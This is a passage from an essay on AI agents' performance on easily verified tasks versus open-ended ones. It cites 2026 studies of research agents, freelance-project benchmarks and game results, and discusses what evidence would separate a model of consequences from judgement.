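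### Tasks that are hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that results like this reflect a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their early tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced.

One possible reason for the gap is that an agent with a quick, reliable check can try something, see whether it worked and try again. Software tests provide such a check, as does a game that moves to the next level. An agent writing a research paper may get no signal until a reviewer reads it, so it has to predict which experiment will be informative and which objections reviewers will raise. Open-ended tasks therefore rely more on the agent's own model of what its choices will lead to. They also require judgement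 about what is worth doing, and a low score doesn't show whether the agent lacked the model or the judgement. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, partly separated the two. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Others put more weight on how quickly such gaps have closed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test first came out, but Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could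 usually do it acceptably in one try. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis by others, according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since late 2025 and has overtaken that of human experts.

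Some of the fastest progress is weak evidence about open-ended work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A win in this game is easy to verify, as in ARC-AGI-3. The freelance results are better evidence because people judge the work, although the newer agents also had better supporting software.

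Both views can be right, because performance on open-ended tasks can improve quickly while performance on verifiable ones improves faster still. The higher freelance score may not mean that agents have become better at improvising. They could complete more projects because they cope better with unexpected events, or because they make fewer mistakes and so have less to recover from. To tell which, researchers would have to break something partway through the same projects and compare how older and newer agents respond.
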